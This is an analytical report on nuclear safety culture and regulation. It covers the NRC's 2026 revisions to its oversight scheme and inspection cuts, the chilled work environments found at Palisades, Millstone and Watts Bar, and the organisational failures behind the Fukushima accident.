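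The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), issued in August, was one of the first reports under the new labels. Palisades, in Michigan, was preparing to restart after its previous owner had closed it permanently. On 11 February 2026, maintenance workers entered a pit that holds fuel-handling machinery to work on the floor. The work plan relied on a survey from the previous September, which had measured contamination on the machinery's framework but not on the floor. Two days later, a technician found that the floor was about 250 times as contaminated as the worst spot in that survey, and 13 times over the level at which the plan required work to stop.

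The workers in the pit wore respirators. People on the level above did not, and radioactivity in the air there was 7 to 13 times the threshold at which the plant's procedures called for stopping work and evacuating. Staff evacuated no one, put up no warning sign and did not record the readings in the corrective action program. Air samplers on several workers' lapels indicated internal doses above 100 millirem, although planners had expected none. Nobody exceeded the annual limit of 5,000 millirem, so the inspectors rated the finding green. They assigned it to problem identification and resolution because staff had not reported the readings promptly enough to prevent a repeat.

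The second finding concerned the lapel samplers. Since 1 January, 29 results had been high enough to require a dose calculation. Staff had entered them on a worksheet for checking whether contamination from elsewhere had spoiled the samples, but they had not evaluated the data or done the calculations that the procedures required. One sample indicated 690 millirem, though some of the samples may well have been spoiled. The inspectors assigned this finding to human performance because staff had not followed procedures.

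The NRC did not fine the company, and the company began a root cause investigation. Each finding counts once, so Palisades had one of the 12 findings it would need for a theme in the first area and one of the 20 it would need in the second.

If inspectors made 11 more findings about problem identification during 2026 and continued at the same rate, the NRC would record a theme in early 2027, again that autumn, and a third time in early 2028, when it would open an issue. It could ask for a culture assessment in the autumn of 2028, more than two and a half years after the work in the pit. The scheme is therefore better at confirming a long decline than at giving early warning of one, although inspectors can informally tell managers about a worrying trend after two quarters.

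Six findings with the same aspect in a year would also have made a theme under the old scheme. The inspectors at Palisades still used the old terms to explain their choice, writing that the plant lacked a "low threshold for identifying issues". That detail may help the company, but the NRC no longer counts it.

### Criticism of the scheme

Few plants reached the thresholds. In 2015 the NRC raised the number of findings with the same aspect needed for a theme from four to six, and added the area-wide count. According to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), plants reached the area threshold 12 times and the aspect threshold six times in the following decade, and the agency opened only two issues.

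NRC staff then applied the old threshold of four to the same decade and found 89 themes. Half of the themes lasted only one assessment period, and only two licensees had the same theme for more than two periods in a row. The staff concluded that licensees were correcting problems without the NRC having to open an issue. That may be true, but the figures do not establish it, because many short-lived themes would also appear if findings clustered by chance and then returned to normal.

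Some inspectors complained that the thresholds were too high and the aspects too numerous. An event often has several causes, so choosing one aspect was partly a matter of judgment. As a plant neared a threshold, inspectors and the company spent more time on that choice. These complaints resemble those about the rating system that the NRC dropped in 2000.

Other critics wanted the NRC to abolish the scheme because plants already had their own programs for monitoring culture. NRC staff objected that the scheme was the only part of the Reactor Oversight Process that tracked safety culture. They cited an earlier NRC review that found plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave column 1 within a year. Such plants were also nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have been the first step towards a serious accident.

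This is the best evidence for the scheme, but it has two weaknesses. First, a plant with many small findings may simply be badly run, in which case a plain count of findings might predict trouble just as well as the cultural labels. Second, the review looked at how aspects accumulated, and the NRC no longer assigns aspects. Staff argued that areas were a stronger indicator because plants had reached the area threshold twice as often, but a threshold that is reached more often does not necessarily predict trouble more accurately.

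### The decisions of 2026

In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress told the NRC to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

On 26 January 2026 the commissioners approved the change from aspects to areas, as the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records. They asked staff to reconsider the thresholds for a theme or propose another objective test. The new labels took effect on 14 May under the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026), and the manual chapter issued that day sets the thresholds at 20 and 12.

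The commissioners also changed how white findings count. Three or more in the same part of the process used to move a plant into column 3, where inspectors would check whether culture was a cause. Now a plant can have any number and stay in column 2, and findings it discovers itself do not count. No plant had reached column 3 through white findings since 2015, so the change may have little effect. The regulator's staff acknowledged that it would remove the culture check in such cases and suggested inspecting the safety-conscious work environment instead. Such an inspection would have missed much of the problem at Davis-Besse, where plant workers had reported the warning signs.

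The Commission made the larger decision on 25 March, when it voted to reduce direct inspection. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives the reduction as 38 per cent, including changes made in 2025 and security changes that were then still proposals. The staff's estimates in the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) are for a typical two-reactor site.

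| Type of inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem identification, performance indicators and events | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The last type of inspection matters most for safety culture. Every two years, a team had examined how well each plant found and fixed its problems. Staff proposed ending these routine visits and having resident inspectors check the same things in smaller annual samples. Regional offices could still send a team if they were worried about a plant. In ten years, inspections of problem identification had produced 972 findings, more than any other procedure, but only 12 were white and none of those came from the team visits. The manual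 chapter issued in May refers to a team inspection every three years, so the routine visits may continue at a longer interval.

Staff also proposed a stricter test for recording a finding, and the Commission approved it. A problem now generally must have had an actual effect, such as shutting down the reactor or disabling safety equipment. Inspectors treat a weakness that might cause trouble later as minor. The company must still correct it, but it does not become a finding or count towards a theme. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the resulting changes to the inspection manual.

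This may weaken the cross-cutting scheme more than the loss of the aspects does. The scheme was meant to collect early signs, such as problems that have not yet done harm. An inspector who saw acid on the lid at Davis-Besse in April 2000, with no known damage underneath, might have struggled to show an actual effect. Staff listed the likely consequence for cross-cutting issues as a drawback of their proposal. If the number of findings falls and the thresholds stay at 20 and 12, even fewer plants will reach them.

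### What remains in force

The policy statement is still in effect. Staff can still consult the descriptions of the 23 aspects when they choose an area. The 2019 manual chapter that contains these descriptions is on a July 2026 NRC list of chapters. If a plant has a theme, 2026 NRC guidance suggests that inspectors look at more of its past violations to make sure the company's remedies address safety culture.

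Executive Order 14300 also led to a long series of new rules. By September, changes to the NRC's fees, mandatory hearings and limits on foreign ownership had taken effect (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). On 1 July the NRC (2026) proposed what it called its most comprehensive update of power plant licensing in decades, covering areas from construction to emergency planning and decommissioning. The announcement does not mention safety culture.

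New rules would not necessarily affect the policy statement, because it was never a rule. But the July package would let companies choose a different framework for quality assurance, the part of the regulations that now requires them to correct problems. Changing that requirement could affect plants more than losing the policy statement, because the NRC can enforce the requirement.

### The argument over fewer inspections

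The NRC's case for fewer inspections relies on 25 years of improving performance. The number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Since 2020 reactors have had about half as many scrams a year as in 2000–2004, despite a slight recent rise. From 2015 the annual number of findings above green was about 70 per cent lower than before. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7 per cent since 2000. In the NRC's announcement (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight program".

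The numbers of scrams and accident precursors are good evidence of improvement because they depend little on how hard inspectors look. The number of findings does depend on that, and staff acknowledged that it fell partly because the rules for rating security problems changed. None of these figures shows how plants would perform with fewer inspections, because the improvement happened under the old program. Davis-Besse also had green ratings for two years while the hole in its reactor lid was growing.

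The cuts are also large in areas where inspectors had been finding serious problems. NRC staff reviewed 84 findings above green from 2015 to 2024. About 35 per cent came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety, where hours fall by between 36 and 56 per cent. Engineering inspections also fall from 280 hours a year to 175, according to the staff's figures. The NRC's announcement nevertheless said that inspections could now focus more on engineering, emergency preparedness and radiation protection.

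Staff warned that fewer inspections could delay finding early signs of decline, and that smaller teams might miss hidden faults. The commissioners had told them in January to back any cuts with data and make sure inspectors would still catch declines as early as possible. Staff plan to review the results by December 2028.

The new program also relies more on resident inspectors, who will take over some of the regional specialists' work. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that the agency still assumes every plant will have at least two. The NRC says seven resident offices were less than 90 per cent staffed in 2025, an improvement on earlier years.

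Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks that test a plant's guards. Nuclear companies will run them instead, and the NRC will observe.

Critics also have reason to question the regulator's independence. The law and the executive order called for less burden before NRC staff had worked out how much inspection plants needed, and staff listed meeting that demand as the first advantage of their plan. E&E News' *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* describes the cuts as part of a reorganization pushed by the Trump administration, which might also close the office that coordinates nuclear security and emergency response. Congress and the president are entitled to decide how much regulation the country should pay for, but their pressure makes it harder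 to tell whether the NRC would have reached the same figure on technical grounds. The performance data alone do not produce the 38 per cent figure, and staff acknowledged that they could not derive the right number of hours from the trends.

### The NRC's own culture

The NRC relies on its staff to object when they think a decision is wrong. It has had an open-door policy and a procedure for differing professional opinions since the late 1970s, according to its *Report of the Task Force on Internal Safety Culture* (2009). Staff can also refuse to concur with a document they are asked to review.

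Lochbaum used a freedom of information request to obtain a report on how these procedures worked in the agency's regional office in Texas. The office had set up a focus group after the NRC's inspector general surveyed the agency's safety culture in 2009. Participants described going to a senior manager about their immediate supervisor and then promptly being confronted by that supervisor. Many believed there was an unspoken rule that "You will concur". One said that a failed differing opinion would be "a black mark". Lochbaum argued that an agency whose own staff do not feel free to raise concerns cannot regulate effectively.

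The report covers one office, and people with complaints may have had more to say than others. But the NRC takes much the same evidence seriously when it comes from a power plant. According to an NRC comparison (2010), the agency's internal task force also found that staff were confused about what "safety culture" meant, although the inspector general's survey had too little data to confirm this.

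In 2025, when staff circulated their plan for fewer inspections, the senior official signing for the Midwestern region, which oversees Palisades, refused to concur. The staff's paper mentions a formal objection to the stricter test for recording findings. The NRC considered the objection and went ahead, but published neither the objection nor its answer, so outsiders cannot judge how well it dealt with the concern.

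## Millstone, Watts Bar and Palisades: workers afraid to raise concerns

NRC inspectors see only a small part of what happens at a plant. The staff of a large plant work more than a million hours a year, while the NRC now plans fewer than 1,300 hours of inspection at a typical site. The agency therefore depends on workers to report what its inspectors miss, as the General Electric engineers did at Peach Bottom. At Millstone in Connecticut, Watts Bar in Tennessee and Palisades in Michigan, the NRC concluded that some workers were afraid to raise concerns.

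### What the law forbids and what the NRC expects

Congress banned retaliation against nuclear workers in 1978, in what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. Workers who think they lost a job or a promotion for raising a safety concern have 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay. Since 1992 they have had to show only that the concern contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway.

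The NRC has its own ban on retaliation, in section 50.7 of its regulations. It applies to licensees and their contractors, and protects workers whether they complain to their employer or go straight to the agency. It also forbids settlements that stop someone from talking to the NRC. The agency can fine a company for breaking the rule or suspend its licence, but only the Labor Department can order the company to reinstate a worker.

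Both bans concern what an employer did to a particular person, and have less effect on what that person's colleagues conclude. Suppose a contractor reports several faulty welds in the spring, and the company does not renew her contract in the summer. The company may have had sound budget reasons, and the Labor Department may rule in its favour. But her colleagues know only that she complained and then left. The next one to find a faulty weld may keep quiet, so the plant can lose a source of warnings even though nobody has broken a rule.

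The NRC therefore looks at the working environment as well as individual cases. It wants every plant to have a safety-conscious work environment. In a 2026 letter about Palisades, the NRC contrasted this with a chilled work environment, where something inhibits a group of employees from reporting safety or regulatory concerns.

The NRC set out its expectations on the freedom of nuclear employees to raise safety concerns in a policy statement in May 1996, after publishing a draft the year before. Like the broader 2011 statement, it is not binding. The NRC wrote that workers should normally go to their employer first, since the employer can fix the problem soonest, but that they may go to the NRC at any time. It also suggested a "holding period", in which a company maintains the pay and benefits of a worker who alleges retaliation until the dispute is resolved. This costs the company little,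 and colleagues can see that the worker did not immediately lose their income for complaining.

The NRC also encouraged companies to have an employee concerns program, though its rules do not require one. Workers can usually raise a concern openly, in confidence or anonymously. Program staff record the concern, judge its urgency, investigate it or find someone uninvolved to do so, and report back to the worker. Managers can use the records to see whether several people in one department have raised similar concerns. Confidentiality is difficult in a team of, say, six people, because a description of the problem may be enough to identify who reported it.

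When the NRC believes that a group of workers has become reluctant to raise safety concerns, it can send the company a chilling effect letter. The first signs may come from workers who contact the agency in confidence, from complaints to the Labor Department or from inspectors' conversations at the plant. Inspectors then interview workers in the affected department. If they find a pattern, the agency describes it in the letter, which is public, and asks what the company will do about it. Inspectors later return to check. The letter carries no fine or order, but local politicians, investors and other workers can read it, and the NRC can issue an order later. The agency leaves out details that might identify its informants, so outsiders can seldom judge how strong the evidence was.

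### Millstone: an engineer's complaint about refuelling

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at the company, noticed a problem with the way it refuelled Unit 1.

Refuelling crews move used fuel into a deep pool, where water carries away its decay heat. The safety analysis for Unit 1 assumed that they would normally move about a third of the core and empty it completely only in unusual circumstances, but they routinely emptied it. Time magazine later reported that crews had sometimes started moving fuel 65 hours after shutdown, although they were supposed to wait 250. Both practices put more heat into the pool than the analysis allowed for, so staff would have had less time to act if the pool's cooling had failed. They also shortened the shutdown, during which replacement electricity cost about $500,000 a day, according to Time.

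Other plants also emptied the whole core, and in November 1995 the NRC amended Unit 1's licence to permit it. Galatis complained that the company had been doing it for years without the required analysis and permission.

He pressed the issue inside the company for more than a year before going to the NRC. By his account, managers lowered his performance rating and passed his personnel file to the company's lawyers. In August 1995 he and a campaign group petitioned the NRC to take action against the company. That December the agency's inspector general reported that NRC staff had known how the company refuelled Unit 1 and had not made it comply with its licence.

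Another Millstone employee had been in this position before Galatis. In 1993 the NRC fined Northeast Utilities $100,000 for harassing Paul Blanch, a supervisor who had questioned the reliability of some safety instruments. By Time's figure, the fine equaled the cost of about five hours of replacement electricity.

Unit 1 shut down for refuelling in November 1995. Time put Galatis on its cover in early March 1996, and by the end of that month the other two reactors had also shut down. The immediate reasons were technical, including doubts about whether equipment at the plant matched its licences. The NRC then decided that none of the three could restart until its commissioners voted to allow it.

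An NRC review group examined how the company and the agency had handled past concerns, and found that for years managers at Millstone had not tolerated dissent. On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent, NRC-approved third party to oversee it. The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, which interviewed staff, reviewed how the company handled concerns and reported at public meetings.

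### Deciding that Millstone had recovered

The company set four criteria, and Little Harbor and the NRC assessed its progress. Employees had to be willing to raise concerns. Line managers had to resolve those concerns properly, and the employee concerns program had to work for people who preferred not to go to a manager. Managers also had to recognize and deal with departments where trust had broken down.

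The first criterion is the hardest to measure. The obvious method is to ask workers, but someone afraid to speak to a manager may also be wary of a survey. Outside interviewers reduce that problem, but Millstone's staff also had a motive to give favourable answers, because the plant would need few workers if it never restarted.

Counting where workers take their concerns avoids some of this. If more concerns go to the company's own program and fewer to the NRC, workers probably trust the company more.

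In August 1997, managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns about work on motor-operated valves. The company investigated, concluded that the dismissals had been wrong, and set up a board of executives to review serious disciplinary decisions before they took effect. The incident was more informative than a survey score because it showed that some managers had not changed after nearly a year of outside oversight, but also that the company had corrected them without waiting for the NRC to prove retaliation.

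Unit 3 restarted in the summer of 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, the year the NRC lifted its order for outside oversight, but Unit 1 never restarted. The shutdowns cost the company more than $1 billion, compared with an NRC fine of $2.1 million in December 1997, then a record. In 1999 the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including making false statements to the NRC about operators' training, and agreed to pay $10 million.

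It is hard to say how much of that bill was due to the treatment of people like Galatis, because the reactors closed over technical problems. But in 1992 he had pointed out a mismatch between the plant and its licence. If the company had taken his complaint seriously, it could have looked for other mismatches while its reactors were still earning money.

### Watts Bar: pressure on the control room

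The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, runs Watts Bar. In a chilling effect letter of 23 March 2016, the NRC told TVA that control room operators did not feel free to use every available route to raise concerns. Operators had also said that managers outside the control room were influencing decisions that belonged to the crew.

Reactor operators hold personal licences from the NRC and are supposed to stop when they are unsure. A manager who wants the plant running may have good technical reasons for overruling their doubts, but an operator who expects to suffer for voicing them may not mention them.

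The central event was a start-up of Unit 1 in November 2015. A reactor's water expands as it heats up, and operators normally draw off the surplus through a system called letdown. That system was out of service, and the crew continued the start-up under pressure from managers. The water level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the reactor's water from boiling, then rose uncontrollably until the operators brought another system back into use. The reactor was not damaged. TVA was also bringing the plant's second reactor into service at the time, which gave managers reason to worry about schedules.

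The NRC also found that TVA had not consistently reviewed proposed dismissals and similar actions for signs of retaliation. TVA had agreed to do these reviews under a 2009 NRC order, prompted by retaliation at another of its plants. In July 2017 it agreed to a second order, which called for better reviews, more training and independent assessments of safety culture.

In November 2020 the NRC proposed fining TVA $903,471 over the start-up, after concluding that staff broke procedures that day and that TVA later gave the NRC incomplete or inaccurate information. The fine was not for the chilled environment, because that is not in itself a violation. The NRC had sent its letter within about four months of the start-up, but proving specific violations took five years, a long wait for operators who wanted to see whether managers would answer for what had happened.

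### Palisades: two departments in 2026

Workers at Palisades had complained of a chilled environment before. At a public meeting reported by Michigan Public (2014), Chris Malich, who had worked in security there since 2009, told NRC officials that people kept promising change but things stayed the same. Another former employee, Jessica Tenhagen, believed she had lost her job the month before for raising concerns about excessive overtime and safety.

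Entergy, which owned the plant then, closed it in May 2022. Holtec International, which had never run a nuclear plant, took it over to dismantle it but then decided to restart it. Holtec's founder, Kris Singh, expected a restart in 2026, ahead of a contract to supply power by March 2027, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Palisades* (2026).

On 20 July 2026 the NRC began a special inspection of the plant's safety-conscious work environment, after finding signs of trouble through routine inspections and "other avenues", which could include confidential reports from workers. Three inspectors, one of whom manages the agency's safety culture program, read selected records, watched people at work and interviewed staff before finishing on 3 September.

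In its letter of 13 October, the NRC told Holtec that the inspectors had found no violations and that most staff felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns. But it had concluded that two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, had a chilled work environment, in which employees hesitated to use every available route for raising concerns because they feared retaliation.

A supply chain department buys a plant's parts and services, and a quality assurance department checks whether other people's work meets the rules. Staff in both may have to delay work that others are impatient to finish, so they are especially exposed to pressure during a restart. The NRC did not give this explanation in its letter, and it asked Holtec to find the causes.

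According to the NRC, Holtec's managers could have seen the problem earlier from information in the plant's corrective action program, its employee concerns program and other sources. They had taken some action by the time of the inspection, but it had not worked in the two departments.

The NRC asked Holtec to tell the workforce about the letter and to have an experienced independent organization evaluate the plant. Holtec had 30 days, until 12 November, to send a plan. The plan had to explain how Holtec would choose independent evaluators, what it would do in the meantime, whether other departments had the same problem, how it would measure the results of any remedy, and how it would address the effectiveness of its two reporting programs. The NRC wanted to meet Holtec about two weeks after receiving the plan.

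### Why the NRC let the restart continue

The NRC had treated improvements in the work environment as part of the case for restarting Millstone and Davis-Besse. At Palisades, it said it remained confident that the "isolated" problems would not adversely affect the restart. It pointed out that other people independently verify work, supervisors oversee it and departments work together. It also found that all plant staff were committed to safe operation, followed procedures and understood their duty to stop and ask when unsure.

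The NRC could reasonably count on independent checks, since defence in depth is meant to allow for a weak layer. But quality assurance does some of this checking, and if its staff hesitate to report a bad part or a skipped test, the plant loses some of that protection.

The finding about commitment is weaker evidence. Nearly everyone in INPO's 2010 survey accepted a duty to raise concerns, but people can accept that duty and still be afraid to act on it.

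The word "isolated" is also premature. The inspectors found that most staff were willing to raise concerns, which is important. But the NRC asked Holtec to find out whether the problem extended beyond the two departments, and it did not ask for the answer before the restart. Waiting for the answer would have delayed Holtec and cost it money, perhaps over a problem confined to a few dozen people. It would also have given the company a stronger reason to investigate quickly.

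The absence of violations is only partly reassuring, because fear of retaliation can spread without anyone breaking a rule. The finding also covers only this inspection.

### The critics and the tilted fuel assembly

Opponents of the restart considered the NRC's letter further proof that Holtec was not ready. Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who has served as an expert witness on the plant, wrote in *An Open Letter to the US Congress on the Current Crisis* (2026) that a majority of staff in the two departments feared retribution, though the NRC's letter gave no proportion. He also said that the NRC had rebuffed his technical objections for three years and was under political pressure to approve restarts. His main argument concerns cracked tubes in the steam generators, which he expects to fail within 18 months of operation. The culture inspection does not settle whether they will.

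NEIS, an Illinois group opposed to the restart, complained in its press release *"Nuclear Amateur Hour" Results in Trifecta of Problems* (2026) that the NRC had ignored independent engineers and largely prevented public input. It also pointed out that nine of 15 candidates had failed their operator licence exam. The failures reflect badly on the candidates' preparation, but they also kept those nine out of the control room.

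Critics often mention the letter alongside a separate fuel-handling mishap. Crews began loading fuel on 30 August, according to *Plan OK'd to Move Tilted Nuclear Fuel Assembly* (gHale, 2026). On 21 September Holtec announced that it had stopped loading because an assembly had tilted after the loading machine released it. The culture inspection had ended by then, and the NRC did not discuss the assembly in its letter. In the same week as the letter, the agency approved Holtec's plan to retrieve the assembly with custom equipment.

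World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that by 30 November Holtec had retrieved it, loaded all 204 assemblies and closed the reactor vessel. Holtec's chief nuclear officer, Fadi Diya, to whom the NRC had addressed its letter, praised the team and said that its focus remained on safety and "disciplined execution". His statement did not mention the two departments. Holtec still had to finish outstanding work, test the safety systems and heat the reactor before starting it, so Palisades may be running before anyone knows whether workers there are less afraid to raise concerns.

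### How the problems came to light

| Plant | What exposed the problem | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Millstone | An engineer's complaints, a petition and a magazine cover, followed by an NRC review | More than four years from Galatis's discovery to the order for outside oversight |
| Watts Bar | Operators' accounts to the NRC | About four months from the disputed start-up to the letter |
| Palisades | Routine inspections and "other avenues", then interviews | Twelve weeks from the start of the special inspection to the letter |

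These times are not strictly comparable, because nobody knows when the fear began at any of the plants. The Palisades time is measured only from when the NRC sent its team, and the plant's own records already contained warnings by then. Still, the NRC probably acted faster in the two later cases. It had no settled method for judging a work environment when Galatis first complained, but by 2026 it had an inspection procedure and a specialist to lead the work.

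Surveys did not expose the problem in any of these cases, possibly because site-wide averages can hide it. Suppose a plant has 600 workers, 30 of them in two chilled departments. If 90 per cent of the other 570 say they feel free to speak, but only 40 per cent of the 30 do, the figure for the whole site is 87.5 per cent, just 2.5 points lower than if the two departments were like the rest. Few managers would investigate so small a difference. Interviewing workers department by department, or reporting survey results that way, is more likely to reveal the problem, although a survey breakdown for a team of six may also reveal who said what.

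Interviewers also need a reason to visit a plant. The NRC's routine inspections provided part of the reason at Palisades. A few months earlier, the Commission had voted to cut the hours for such inspections.

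## Fukushima, 2011: an industry that assumed its plants were safe

Unlike the workers at Millstone and Palisades who feared what their managers might do if they raised a problem, managers and regulators in Japan before 2011 feared how the public might react if they admitted that a serious nuclear accident could happen.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. Its three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators powered their cooling. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site, where the ground around Units 1 to 4 was only 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled the generators and most of the batteries, so the operators lost their pumps and many of their instruments. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the agency's Director General with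 five technical volumes, describes what followed. Decay heat had damaged Unit 1's core within about five hours of the tsunami. Unit 3 had battery power for about two days, and a steam-driven pump at Unit 2 ran for about 68 hours without battery power, but the fuel in both reactors eventually melted. Hydrogen exploded at three units, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

The flood defeated the first three levels of the plant's defence in depth at once. Key safety equipment was neither in watertight rooms nor on higher ground, so the flood could reach all of it.

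### The tsunami estimates of 2002 and 2008

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant, originally designed it for a tsunami of about 3 metres. In 2002 the company recalculated the height with a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, got 5.7 metres, and raised some pump motors. The method relied heavily on records of past earthquakes, which included no great earthquake directly off Fukushima.

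That July, however, a panel of government seismologists warned that a large, tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. They put the chance of one somewhere along it at about 20 per cent in 30 years. According to evidence in later lawsuits, the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake would do to the plant, then dropped the request when the company objected.

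In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the seismologists' forecast to calculate waves of up to 15.7 metres on the south side of the site. They expected a seawall to cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. That July Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study whether the forecast was sound. The company did not protect the plant against such a wave in the meantime. It gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

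TEPCO had reasons to wait. Experts disagreed about the forecast, and the engineers had modelled an earthquake known from another stretch of coast. The 2011 earthquake was also far larger than the one they had modelled. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other executives of criminal negligence, partly because it found the forecast too unreliable to have obliged them to stop the plant. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and one of the others in 2025, after the third had died.

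But by asking for more study, TEPCO treated the plant as safe until someone proved otherwise, the reverse of the "conservative bias" that INPO later asked for. Watertight doors, spare batteries and a generator on the hill behind the plant would have been cheaper than a seawall and would have helped against waves of many heights, so TEPCO did not need to settle the scientific argument before installing them.

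### Falsified records and a regulator inside the ministry

In August 2002, a month after the seismologists' forecast, the regulator revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants in the 1980s and 1990s. It listed 29 suspected cases, many involving cracks in the steel cylinders around reactor cores. Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors for General Electric, had told the government about the problem in 2000. Officials let TEPCO know who their informant was and took two years to make the problem public. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

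At the time, Japan had no standard for how much cracking was acceptable in a plant already in service. Staff who thought a crack was harmless could expect a long shutdown if they reported it, and some left such cracks out of the record. The lack of a standard gave them a motive other than indifference to safety, though it does not excuse the falsification.

The regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), created in 2001 as part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The second technical volume of the IAEA's report lists NISA's weaknesses. Its inspectors could visit plants only at certain times. Its staff changed jobs every two or three years, so they depended on the companies for expertise. It often recommended voluntary measures where it could have set written requirements. NISA also spent much of its time on the falsified records and other incidents, which left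 less time for long-term questions such as tsunamis. A guide revised in 2006 covered tsunamis, but NISA had no legal power to apply it to plants that were already licensed.

A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, set design guides. When it reviewed its guide on the total loss of electricity, it invited the power companies to play a large part. The resulting report acknowledged that a blackout lasting many hours could damage a reactor core, but concluded that Japan's power supplies were reliable enough. TEPCO and another utility had called a stricter guide "going too far". The commission did not change the guide, which was still in force in March 2011.

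After an earthquake hit TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, Niigata Prefecture considered an evacuation drill that combined an earthquake with a nuclear emergency. NISA replied that such a combination was extremely unlikely. Other officials worried that people might form "the mistaken view that major natural disasters are likely to initiate a nuclear emergency". The prefecture instead held a drill for a nuclear emergency in heavy snow.

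### What the inquiries found

| Inquiry | Evidence | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Commission of the Diet, Japan's parliament (July 2012) | Interviews with 1,167 people, public hearings, legal power to demand documents | Collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO |
| Government committee (July 2012) | Interviews with 772 people, technical analysis | Poor preparation by organizations that did not expect a severe accident |
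| TEPCO's reform task force (2012–13) | The company's own records and staff | Fear that admitting a risk would close the plants |
| IAEA (2015) | About 4,900 facts from the earlier inquiries and other sources, for the part on people and organizations | A shared assumption that the plants were safe enough |

The Diet's commission, under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It also described how the power companies had lobbied against new rules through their trade federation. The government's committee, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, decided at the outset not to assign blame and paid more attention to training and emergency planning.

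The investigations also disagreed about the physical cause. The Diet's commission could not rule out that the earthquake had damaged Unit 1's cooling before the tsunami arrived. The government's committee found no sign that it had, and the IAEA later concluded that the safety systems had withstood the shaking. If the earthquake did damage the cooling, protecting other Japanese plants against floods would not have been enough.

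In June 2012 TEPCO maintained in its internal investigation that the tsunami had exceeded anything the company could have expected. A few months later its reform task force, set up under new management, gave a different account. In a passage the IAEA quotes, TEPCO admitted that managers had feared losing their permit or facing a long shutdown if they acknowledged that an event could exceed the design standards. They thought announcing a higher tsunami risk would bring "demands for absolutely safe countermeasures" and that the plant would have to shut down until these were in place. The new managers had a reason to distance themselves from the old ones, since they wanted to restart other reactors. But the admission damaged the company's defence, so it is better evidence of motive than an outsider's guess.

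The IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, wrote in his foreword that another major factor was the widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable". Operators accepted this, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. To examine the assumption, the agency's experts extended a method for assessing safety culture at a single company to cover the operator, the regulator and the public. They sorted their facts into categories and looked for patterns in how the three had influenced one another. For example, NISA rejected better emergency plans partly because it had told citizens that a major accident would not happen.

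TEPCO's admission does not fit the word "unthinkable" well, because its engineers had calculated the wave and its managers had thought about what would happen if people found out. The IAEA's experts answered that people knew many of the separate facts but had not imagined them together, with several reactors losing power at once during a regional disaster. That explanation is convincing for the missing emergency plans but less so for the tsunami estimate, where the managers seem to have been protecting a public claim as much as holding a belief.

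### The argument over national culture

In his preface to the English edition of the Diet commission's report, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He traced its fundamental causes to habits such as "reflexive obedience", a reluctance to question authority, and insularity. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. The Japanese edition did not contain this cultural explanation.

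Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studies Japan, objected in the Financial Times that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it. TEPCO's executives and NISA's officials had made particular decisions, and other people could have made different ones.

The commission's own evidence supports Curtis. TEPCO and its trade federation resisted new rules and often got their way, so the company did not obey its regulator reflexively. Other Japanese utilities shared TEPCO's national culture but behaved differently. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. At the Tokai plant, south of Fukushima, the owner had begun raising a wall around its seawater pumps after the local government published a new tsunami estimate. The unfinished work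 kept enough pumps dry to cool the reactor. Both plants also faced smaller waves relative to their defences, so their survival does not prove that their managers were wiser in every respect.

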